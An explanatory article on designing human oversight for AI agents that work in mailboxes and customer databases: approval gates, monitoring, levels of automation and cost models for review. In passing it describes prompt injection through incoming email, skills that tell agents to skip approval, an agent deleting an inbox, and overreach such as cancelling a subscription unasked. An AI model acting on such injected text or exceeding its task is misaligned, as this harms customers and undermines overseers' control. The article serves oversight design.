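# Human-AI teaming protocols for software agents that act on email, records and other organisational systems

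## What is a human-AI teaming protocol, and why do software agents need one?

A human-AI teaming protocol is a set of rules that divides work between people and a software agent. It sets out which actions need a person's approval first, which the agent may take alone, who monitors the unapproved actions, and who can stop or reverse an action. These rules become necessary once agents work in organisational systems, meaning the mailboxes, calendars, customer databases and file stores where an organisation keeps or does its work.

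An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A model on its own only produces text, but tools let it send a message or delete a record. Agents are meant to run without a person involved at every step, as described in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

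A company might give an agent access to its shared customer mailbox so that it can sort incoming mail, draft and send replies, and update customer records in a database. A customer writes that she has moved house and asks why her last invoice was so high. The agent finds her record, changes the address, drafts a reply about the invoice, and archives her message once the reply has gone out. But if another customer has the same name, the agent may change that customer's address instead, and their next parcel will go to her new house.

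### How agents differ from earlier office automation

Offices have long used software that handles mail automatically. A typical rule moves every message with "invoice" in the subject line to the accounts folder, and anyone who reads the rule knows what it will do. In older applications, according to Luo and Leon-Garcia's *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), programmers commonly settle the behaviour in advance, in code and workflow rules. An agent works out its behaviour while it runs, including for situations that nobody listed beforehand. The AI company Anthropic drew the same distinction in *Building effective agents* (December 2024), where a "workflow" sends a model down paths that a programmer has fixed, while an "agent" directs its own steps and use of tools. People therefore cannot approve an agent's exact steps before it starts, but they can approve classes of action in advance or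 single actions as they come up.

Agents also work faster than people read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Suppose the mailbox agent drafts 300 replies a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking every draft would take ten hours. Checking none is hardly better. If the agent gets a single reply right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets $k$ replies in a row right with probability $p^k$, a formula that Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, apply to repeated runs of an agent. At 99% accuracy, the chance of a day without a wrong reply is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. (Errors with a common cause, such as an out-of-date price list, would arrive in a bunch instead.)

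An agent signs in to the mailbox and the database with a person's account or a service account, using secret keys or tokens, and can do whatever that account can do. Scripts have long held credentials too, but a script uses them only in the ways its author wrote down. The six agencies give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permission. They also describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation grants it broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions. An attacker who has taken over an add-on scheduling component can then change accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

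Anyone can write to the example mailbox, which is a further weakness because the agent reading it can alter customer records. A stranger's email may contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agencies' overall advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would limit the example agent to little more than sorting mail.

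### How a tool call reaches the mailbox

A tool call is one request by an agent to outside software, such as "send this message" or "delete this record". The model only writes the request. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool calls and can block, delay or log them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, since the harness determines what the model can see and do.

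Many harnesses exchange these requests in a format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a protocol in the technical sense, a format for messages between programs. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, which the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the change of address would travel roughly as follows:

1. The database's server publishes a list of its tools. Each has a name, usually a description, and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The server can limit the list to the tools that the caller's permissions cover.
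2. The harness gives the model this list, together with the task and the customer's message.
3. The model answers with a request: the tool's name, say "update_record", and its arguments, here the customer number, the field and the new address.
4. The harness compares the request with its own rules. It then sends the request on, refuses it, or holds it for a person.
5. The server checks the caller's permissions and the inputs, makes the change and returns a result. The harness passes the result to the model, which picks its next step.

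The loop goes on until the agent finishes the task or reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Zhu and Cai want designers to separate three roles along this path: the model proposes an action, the harness applies a policy, and the service gives the final authorisation. A request that the harness holds back has no effect on the database, however confident the model's text sounds. This makes step 4 the natural place for an approval gate, where an action waits until a person, or a program acting for one, allows it. The gate works less well for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, as some do where an application offers no such interface. The harness then receives a click at a position on the screen, and its effect depends on which window is open.

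MCP itself does not specify how to divide work between people and agents. Its specification recommends ("SHOULD") that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that client software ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It requires ("MUST") input checks and access controls. It mandates no particular way of involving the user, so one product that follows the specification could ask for confirmation before sending every email, while another could never ask.

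A person may also take hours to answer. Older implementations commonly kept a program paused until the reply came, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Under the July 2026 revision, the server can end its response with a notice that it needs input, and the client repeats the request once the person has answered. Long waits are now technically easy to support, and somebody has to decide how long an action may wait and what happens when that time runs out.

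### Where a person can enter

People can take part in an agent's work at seven points, each of which gives them a different view of it. Before the agent starts, a person sets the task. The wording settles much of what the agent may do, but an instruction like "clear the backlog" leaves open whether it may archive an old complaint that nobody has answered. The person may then approve a plan, such as answering the address changes first and leaving invoice disputes to staff. While the agent runs, a person can approve a single action, watch the stream of actions, or stop the agent. Afterwards, a person can check the results and undo some of them. They can quickly restore an archived message, for example, but can't take back a reply that has reached a customer.

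Zhu and Cai give a similar list and point out what a reviewer can miss at each position. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later tool call, such as the customer number of a different woman with the same name, while someone who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds.

Monitoring means watching what an agent does or has done to notice when something is wrong. Intervention means refusing, correcting, pausing, stopping or reversing an action. A protocol has to assign both, because either is of little use without the other. Someone who reads the agent's log but isn't allowed to pause it can only call somebody who is. If the person with authority to stop the agent doesn't receive the log, she may hear about a problem first from customers. Zhu and Cai say the person overseeing the agent must be able to inspect the evidence, reject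 or change a plan, pause the run, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state.

### In the loop and on the loop

The most common terms for these arrangements are "in the loop", where nothing runs until a person agrees, and "on the loop", where an action runs unless a person steps in. Engineers have also drawn up finer scales, called levels of automation. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses much the same definitions and adds "out of the loop" for an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance. In its collection of published agent loops, 36% include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect a live system. The paper is about coding agents, so the share may well differ for office agents.

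Practitioners also describe approval as normal today. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all interviewees agreed that a person in the loop is the current default, and many expect a move to on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start, followed by a gradual release.

Usage is looser than the definitions, though. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person supplies feedback that improves the model. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) also criticises how the label is used, because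 many systems that carry it only advise a person who makes every decision, so the problem of controlling an agent hardly arises.

Even in the strict sense, "human in the loop" is still vague until the protocol also specifies when the person steps in, what they see and how much time they have. In the example of the high invoice, a manager who approved the morning's plan never sees the text of the reply. If she is asked only "Send reply to customer?", she cannot tell that the agent has quoted the wrong amount. She could tell if she saw the draft, the invoice and the record side by side, provided she had two minutes to check it and no long queue of other drafts. All three companies could truthfully report a human in the loop. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, Zhu and Cai call the exchange notification rather than control.

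*ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on agent testing, notes that on-the-loop monitoring scales better than direct approval but relies on the system to raise meaningful warnings. If the mailbox agent's daily summary reads "212 messages archived", the person reading it can't tell that one of them was a complaint.

### A protocol for the example mailbox

The table below shows one possible protocol for the company's agent. The shift lead is the employee on duty for the mailbox, and the records owner is responsible for the customer database. The time limits are examples.

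| Action | Who acts | Who monitors | Who may intervene | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message or record | Agent, alone | Records owner, from a weekly log of what the agent opened | Records owner can withdraw access | Nothing waits; the agent carries on |
| Archive a message | Agent, alone | Shift lead, from a daily list with sender and subject | Anybody on the team can move a message back | Nothing waits; the message stays archived and recoverable |
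| Send a reply outside the company | Agent drafts; the harness sends after approval | Shift lead, who sees the full text, the recipient and the customer's record | Shift lead can edit or refuse; anybody on the team can pause the agent | The draft stays unsent; after four hours the harness alerts a second reviewer |
| Change a customer record | Agent, after a ten-minute delay | Shift lead, who sees the old and new values | Shift lead can cancel during the delay; records owner can restore the old value for 30 days | The change goes through |
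| Delete a customer record | Records owner; the agent may only propose it | A second employee, from the deletion log | Records owner can refuse; the second employee can restore from backup | The proposal lapses after two working days and the record stays |

People fill in such a table before the agent runs. The security news site CyberScoop reported the agencies' view that system designers, not the agent, should decide which high-impact actions need a signature.

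The last column determines whether the shift lead is in the loop or on the loop. She is in the loop for replies, which the agent holds if she doesn't respond, and on the loop for changes of record, which go ahead if she doesn't respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for slow approvals, in which the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or chat and resumes when the person approves. That leaves open what the agent should do when the person is on holiday. Holding the reply is the safer default here, but customers wait, drafts pile up, and the second reviewer inherits a queue that they may be tempted to approve without reading.

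The row for reading includes a log because reading can expose private details to the model. An archiving mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it. Deletion has the strictest row because a backup may be incomplete and an agent can delete a great deal in a short time, as one did with an inbox in February 2026. The row for changing a record is probably the weakest. It applies the same rule to a corrected spelling and a new bank account number, and a careful company would split it in two. Its ten-minute delay also helps only when somebody is at a desk. At three in the morning nobody is, so the agent changes records with no one on the loop unless the harness holds the changes until the shift lead arrives.

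## What did earlier automation teach about dividing work with people?

One early way to divide work between people and machines was to list what each does better and assign tasks accordingly. Engineers call this the Fitts list approach, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* lists people as better at inductive reasoning and judgement, and machines as better at quick responses and deduction. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reported that several writers already found the approach insufficient because it leaves out how the two sides work together and how people keep up their skills and motivation. For the example mailbox, such a list would assign drafting to the agent and judgement to the shift lead, but it would not specify how she would learn that a draft needs judgement.

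### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and the two proposed a scale of levels to counter that idea. It has ten levels, which later papers word slightly differently. Six of them run roughly as follows:

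- Level 1: the person makes every decision and carries out every action without help.
- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts and then always informs the person.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

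Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The shift lead manages by consent when she is in the loop for replies, and by exception when she is on the loop for changes of record. Exception suits actions that are easy to reverse, or where a delay would do more harm than a mistake. Consent takes more of the shift lead's time but is safer for all other actions.

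Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level, though according to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to. A single level also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore applied levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, software could make a diagnosis while a doctor chooses the treatment, or the other way round.

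The example protocol looks like this on their grid:

| Function | Reply about an invoice | Change of address | Deletion of a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Agent alone: reads the message and fetches the invoice | Agent alone: reads the message and looks up the name | Agent alone: searches for old records |
| Analysing it | Agent alone: works out why the amount was high | Agent alone: matches the sender to a record | Agent alone: judges that nobody needs the record |
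| Deciding | Agent drafts; shift lead approves, edits or refuses (level 5) | Agent decides; shift lead has ten minutes to veto (level 6) | Agent suggests; records owner decides (level 4) |
| Acting | Harness sends the reply | Database server makes the change | Records owner deletes the record by hand (level 1) |

The protocol limits how the agent decides and acts, but in all three columns the agent gathers and analyses information alone. If it fetches the wrong customer's invoice, the shift lead receives a draft that clearly and accurately explains the wrong bill. She also sees the customer's record next to the draft, but the agent picked that record too. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted heavy automation of gathering and analysis where the software had proved reliable, but of decisions only where the risk was low. By that standard, the company would need to know how often the agent finds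 the right record before relying on a later approval gate.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She described a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

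Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Yet operators take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they ought to be more skilled than average. They also need to understand what the plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding, but an operator who has to act on an alarm at once starts with very little of it.

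Drawing on vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can copy down readings without taking them in. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and weighs more factors than they do. At best they can judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why their judgement should override the computer's.

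Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice during normal work.

Bainbridge noted that the first people to monitor automatic systems in industrial plants were former manual operators, and worried that their successors would lack that experience. The concern partly applies to agents that handle email. A shift lead who hasn't written an invoice reply for a year will probably be slower to spot a wrong one, and a new colleague may never have written any.

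An office agent is much easier to stop than an industrial plant, though. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown after a fault wherever that is simple and cheap. This is impossible for an aircraft in flight but usually fine for software that sorts mail. She also suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A shift lead could do the same by answering the first ten messages of the day herself. Where a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wanted the computer to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even at some loss of efficiency. An office agent that worked this way would lose some of the speed that companies buy agents for.

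Her advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways is harder to apply to language models, because they can write a wrong reply as fluently as a right one. Coding agents raise similar problems. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) draw on this older research in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* when they ask which of an agent's decisions a user should verify.

### What experiments found when automation failed

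Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from experience of industrial plants. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in the laboratory, using a navigation task in which people worked with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored specialist knowledge. After the system failed, people who had worked with it took longer to make decisions and had lower situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The loss was smaller with intermediate levels of automation, which left people more control, than with full automation.

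Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing, in which people follow along without working out the situation for themselves. If that is right, a shift lead who reads a finished draft reply will understand the customer's problem less well than a colleague who writes the reply, even when both have read the customer's message.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 for performance means that it always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 that it always fell. They then averaged the values:

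| Measure | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse recovery when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, because taller trees fall farther. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The mailbox agent crosses that boundary in every column of the grid, because it suggests an action even for deletions, which the records owner decides.

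Results varied a good deal around these averages. Some of the 18 experiments found no trade-off, and several didn't measure performance after a failure. "Failure" here meant a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand. An agent that writes to the wrong customer keeps running, so nobody receives a signal to take over. These results provide no evidence that people do better in that case because the agent is still helping.

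Laboratory tasks may also be a poor guide to complicated workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems designers of real systems face. The trade-off is still a good reason to test a protocol with the agent failing as well as working, but a company can't use these correlations to estimate its own error rate.

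### What people and agents need from each other

A level of automation describes how much the agent does, but not what the shift lead needs from the agent to help it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents interdependence analysis, a method developed in work on robots to identify such needs. The designer breaks a job into steps and names the capacity each step requires. For each possible performer, the designer notes whether it can do the step reliably, can do it with some errors, needs help, or can't do it. The designer also notes whether other team members could make the step faster or more reliable, or whether the step depends on them.

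One row for the mailbox agent could read:

| Step | Capacity required | If the agent performs it | If the shift lead performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sender's record | Telling apart two customers with the same name | The agent can do it with some errors; the shift lead can make it more reliable | The shift lead can do it reliably; the agent can make it faster by listing the matches |

The next task is to work out what the interface must provide to make that help possible, which Johnson and colleagues divide into observability, predictability and directability. Here, observability means the shift lead can see that the agent found two matches and why it chose one. Predictability means she knows beforehand what the agent does when it finds two, for example that it always stops. Directability means she can pick the other record before the change goes through.

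The example protocol falls short on this row. It shows the shift lead the old and new values and lets her cancel, but it doesn't tell her that a second customer exists. Whether she has ten minutes or ten hours to cancel would make little difference, because the old and new addresses both look plausible. Showing her the second match would probably help more.

### Whose instruction wins

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

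Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, an air traffic controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller didn't know what TCAS had instructed. German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on TCAS were inconsistent, incomplete and partly contradictory.

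In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified its procedures for TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system. Pilots must follow TCAS instructions even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule gives the machine's instructions priority over the person's, which is sensible because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate with each other, while a controller may be working from an older radar picture. But the rule protects people only if both crews follow it.

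A protocol for an agent also needs a rule of this kind. Suppose a manager tells the mailbox agent to clear the backlog by noon, and at eleven the shift lead pauses it because a reply looked wrong. If the manager then repeats the order without knowing about the pause, the agent has conflicting instructions from two people with authority, and the manager is the more senior. Without a rule, the result depends on which message arrived last or how the model happens to weigh them.

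Agents can also take instructions from files that nobody in the office wrote. Many load "skills", reusable packages of instructions that people copy from one another. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million English-language skills and estimated that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking. In their hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally. Most are not malicious and are there to let a task run without interruption. A company whose protocol requires approval could still load a skill that tells the agent to skip it.

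For the mailbox, the order of precedence could be that a pause by anyone on the team overrides every instruction to continue, including the manager's, and that only the shift lead can lift it. On customer records, the records owner would override the shift lead. Skills could add checks but not remove them, and text in incoming mail would have no authority. Putting the pause first works because work on a mailbox can usually wait. The two crews over Überlingen could not pause, so aviation needed a rule about which manoeuvre to follow.

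### When a combination beats either side alone

Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee a better result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A company that compares its staff's work only before and after it introduces an AI system could therefore see a gain even if the system would have done better alone.

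Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI alone. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

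The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI showed a loss on decision tasks. On creative tasks, such as writing a text, they showed an average gain of 0.19, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) later pooled studies of creative work with generative AI and found that people with AI did better than people without it but had less varied ideas. That comparison does not show whether the AI would have done as well by itself.

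Researchers had seen similar losses much earlier. Bainbridge mentioned a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. In the 1999 experiment *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and a system did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. When the system took over choosing among the options, people had less work and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. So it can matter which part of a decision people share with a machine, and sharing all of it may be a bad choice.

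The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's agents, and models have improved a great deal since then. If the old pattern holds, there are now more tasks on which a person's involvement lowers average accuracy. But an approval gate, unlike a decision aid, is meant to stop a few very damaging actions, and the company accepts some delay and some wrong refusals in exchange. An average over all decisions can hide whether the gate stopped those actions. A company could reasonably let the agent sort mail without a second opinion and still require the records owner to approve deletions.

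### Levels defined by the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) return to a scale of levels but define each level by the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can run at a low level of autonomy.

| User's role | Division of work | Example in the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The shift lead writes a reply and asks the agent to shorten it |
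| Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and either can take over | The shift lead answers the disputes while the agent answers the rest |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | The agent asks which of two customers has moved |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs consent or gets stuck | The shift lead approves a finished reply |
| Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch and stop it | The shift lead reads the daily list of archived messages |

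A role is easier to staff than a number from one to ten because it shows what the person has to be ready to do. The shift lead in the example is an approver for replies and an observer for archived messages, and her ten-minute veto over address changes falls somewhere between the two. The protocol has no consultant, but the mistake with the two customers shows the need for one, since the agent could have asked, before changing anything, which of them had moved.

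## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

A company that makes the shift lead an approver must also decide which actions need her approval. If the agent asked her about every action, it would save her little time, and she would probably start approving requests by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this as approval fatigue. If the agent asked too rarely, it could do irreversible damage. Designers therefore usually sort actions by what would happen if they were wrong.

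### Properties used to sort actions

An action that somebody can undo rarely needs approval, but restoring the data may not reverse the consequences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, treats these as separate questions. The records owner can restore an old address in seconds, but a parcel that has already left will still go to the wrong house.

Actions that reach people outside the company are harder to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action and rates messages to customers and third parties as hard to reverse. If agents are judged only by their actions, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is a lower risk in that scheme than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Whether a person must approve an agent's actions is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

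Actions that look minor can cause greater losses when they involve money or private data. For example, a refund could go to a stranger if the bank account number is wrong. The number of items involved also matters, separately from the harm each one does. *AURA-Eval* treats leaking the same credentials to one person and to a thousand as equally severe but different in scale.

The last property is whether the action was part of the task. Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the person gave, even if it looks helpful. For example, an agent overreaches if it answers a customer's question about the high invoice and then cancels her subscription because she sounded annoyed. This property affects how likely the action is to be a mistake, while the others affect how bad a mistake would be. A small action outside the task may therefore need approval when the same action inside it would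 not.

The name of a tool reveals little about any of this. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, sorted calls to calendar, email and file tools into four tiers:

| Tier | Kind of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads only | Searching a calendar |
| R1 | Reversible change with little impact | Drafting an email without sending it; renaming one's own file |
| R2 | Change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Sending an email outside the company; sharing a file |
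| R3 | Destructive change, or one that is hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file; deleting emails in bulk |

The tier depends on the whole call, including its arguments, so deleting only the emails that match a narrow filter can rank lower than deleting emails with no filter. Younesi offers the tiers as research annotations, not as a security standard. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that a single click on a screen can confirm a destructive operation.

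### Three tiers of approval

A common scheme, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also uses, has three tiers. The harness runs some actions without telling anybody, runs others and notifies a person, and makes the rest wait for approval. The example mailbox could use them as follows:

| Action | Usual tier | Details that change the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | Run | Wait, if the agent wants to export the whole customer list |
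| Archive a message | Run and notify, through the daily list | Wait, for 5,000 messages or for an unanswered complaint |
| Send a reply | Wait | Run and notify, for a fixed text confirming that the message has arrived |
| Change a customer record | Run and notify, after the ten-minute delay | Wait, for a bank account number or if two customers match |
| Delete a customer record | Wait; the records owner deletes it by hand | Refuse, if the agent proposes to empty the database |

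If the harness had kept a list, the team could move 5,000 archived messages back almost as easily as one, but any customers among the senders who were still owed a reply would be left waiting until somebody noticed. The agent might also archive them one at a time, and each call would look harmless. The harness therefore has to count archived messages over the day as well as within each call. In a mailbox that receives about 300 messages a day, a daily limit of 400 would leave room for ordinary work.

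Some designs adjust the risk tier automatically. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives each tool a base risk level and raises it for circumstances such as quantity, so creating one support ticket is low risk and creating 50 at once is medium. Only high-risk actions require a person's approval, so the batch of 50 still runs without it. A company that adopts such a scale should test it on its own largest plausible batch.

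*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a simpler scheme for personal agents. Tools that stay within the agent's own environment run without approval, and every call that reaches beyond it needs consent. This rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to estimate consequences. But almost everything the mailbox agent does reaches beyond that environment, so the shift lead would have to approve every message before the agent archives it.

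A scheme also needs a rule for actions that nobody thought of. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* first blocks everything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows everything on a list of safe ones, and sends whatever remains to a person, so unfamiliar actions wait for approval. Somebody has to maintain the lists, which becomes a burden if the categories are too fine, while categories that are too coarse delay safe actions.

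Products differ in what they ask a person to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems that ask for approval during a run. Most ask about single commands or calls. Some estimate the risk and ask only above a threshold, and some let users write standing rules that allow, ask about or forbid a class of actions. Asking about each command gives a person precise control, but it treats a command that lists files the same as one that deletes them.

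### When a gate is worth its cost

The tiers leave open where exactly to draw the line. The following rule is this reference's own illustration of how to think about it. It compares the expected cost of an action with and without an approval gate, using six quantities:

- $p$: the chance that the action is wrong
- $d$: the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- $L$: the loss if a wrong action runs
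- $c$: the cost of one review
- $f$: the chance that the reviewer refuses a proper action
- $B$: the cost of such a refusal

Without a gate, the expected cost is $pL$. With a gate, the company pays for the review, still suffers the loss from wrong actions that the reviewer misses, and sometimes pays for refusing a proper one:

$$c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fB$$

The gate is cheaper when this is less than $pL$, which simplifies to

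$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot B$$

The left side is the loss the gate prevents, and the right side is what the gate costs. Suppose a review takes two minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour, so $c$ is €1. Suppose also that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer refuses 3% of correct actions, and each wrongful refusal costs €5.

| Case | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ | Loss prevented | Cost of the gate | Use a gate? |
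|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that could lose a customer | 0.02 | 0.6 | €500 | €6.00 | €1.15 | Yes |
| Message archived by mistake | 0.02 | 0.6 | €2 | €0.02 | €1.15 | No |
| The same reply, with a hurried reviewer | 0.02 | 0.1 | €500 | €1.00 | €1.15 | No |

The agent is no safer in the last case than in the first. Each reply still carries an expected loss of €10 without a gate, and the hurried reviewer raises the total to €10.15. With these numbers, she has to catch about 11.5% of wrong replies before her reviews pay for themselves. The company could show her the invoice next to the draft so that she catches more errors, or stop the agent from sending that kind of reply. Either would be better than letting the agent send replies unchecked.

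*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a related result for agents that check stored information before using it. A check is worthless if none of its possible results would change the decision. Review by a manager who approves every request is a check of this kind, so $d$ is zero.

The rule ignores that reviewers can also make things worse. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that a person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an uninformative one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With the paper's standard penalty for asking, a robot that diagnoses its own failures correctly 40% of the time should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4, compared with 7.0 for acting alone. At 80% accuracy it should act alone, because the expected penalty is 3.0, compared with 4.8 for asking. If the penalty for asking is a third as large, the robot should ask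 until its own accuracy reaches 82%. If it is a little over three times as large, the robot should never ask. These calculations are for a robot with prepared repairs, but they show how much the answer can change when only the penalty for using a person's time changes.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the published method closest to the gate rule, which also multiplies the chance of an error by its consequence. The method estimates the consequence from a fixed severity for each tool and a factor for scope, such as the number of records or the amount of money. It then picks the least burdensome of several safeguards, including an automated check, a trial run in an isolated copy and a person's approval.

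Zhang and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 runs of 6,000 tasks each. When the system gave the most scrutiny to the actions it was least sure about, 14.75% of tasks had a harmful side effect. Their rule reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. Ranking actions by chance of error times consequence reduced it further, to 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. An agent's uncertainty alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding which actions need approval, at least in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues assumed that approval removes 96% of errors, but say they did not measure this. The ranking of the methods could change if reviewers caught only 10%.

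They also tried giving each task an overall risk budget, and with the same amount of computing, the share of harmful tasks rose to 11.82%. Once an agent had used up its budget, the system directed its scrutiny at low-risk actions late in the task. This is a reason to count archived messages separately, as in the mailbox example, rather than give the agent one general allowance.

All these rules need numbers that a company may not have. It can estimate $p$ and $d$ by checking a sample of past actions, but $L$ is harder to estimate. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask clarifying questions, notes that wasted time and irreversible harm have no obvious common unit. An average loss of €500 may also come from many harmless replies and one that reveals a customer's medical condition to her employer. A company would do better to require approval for all such actions than to argue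 about the average.

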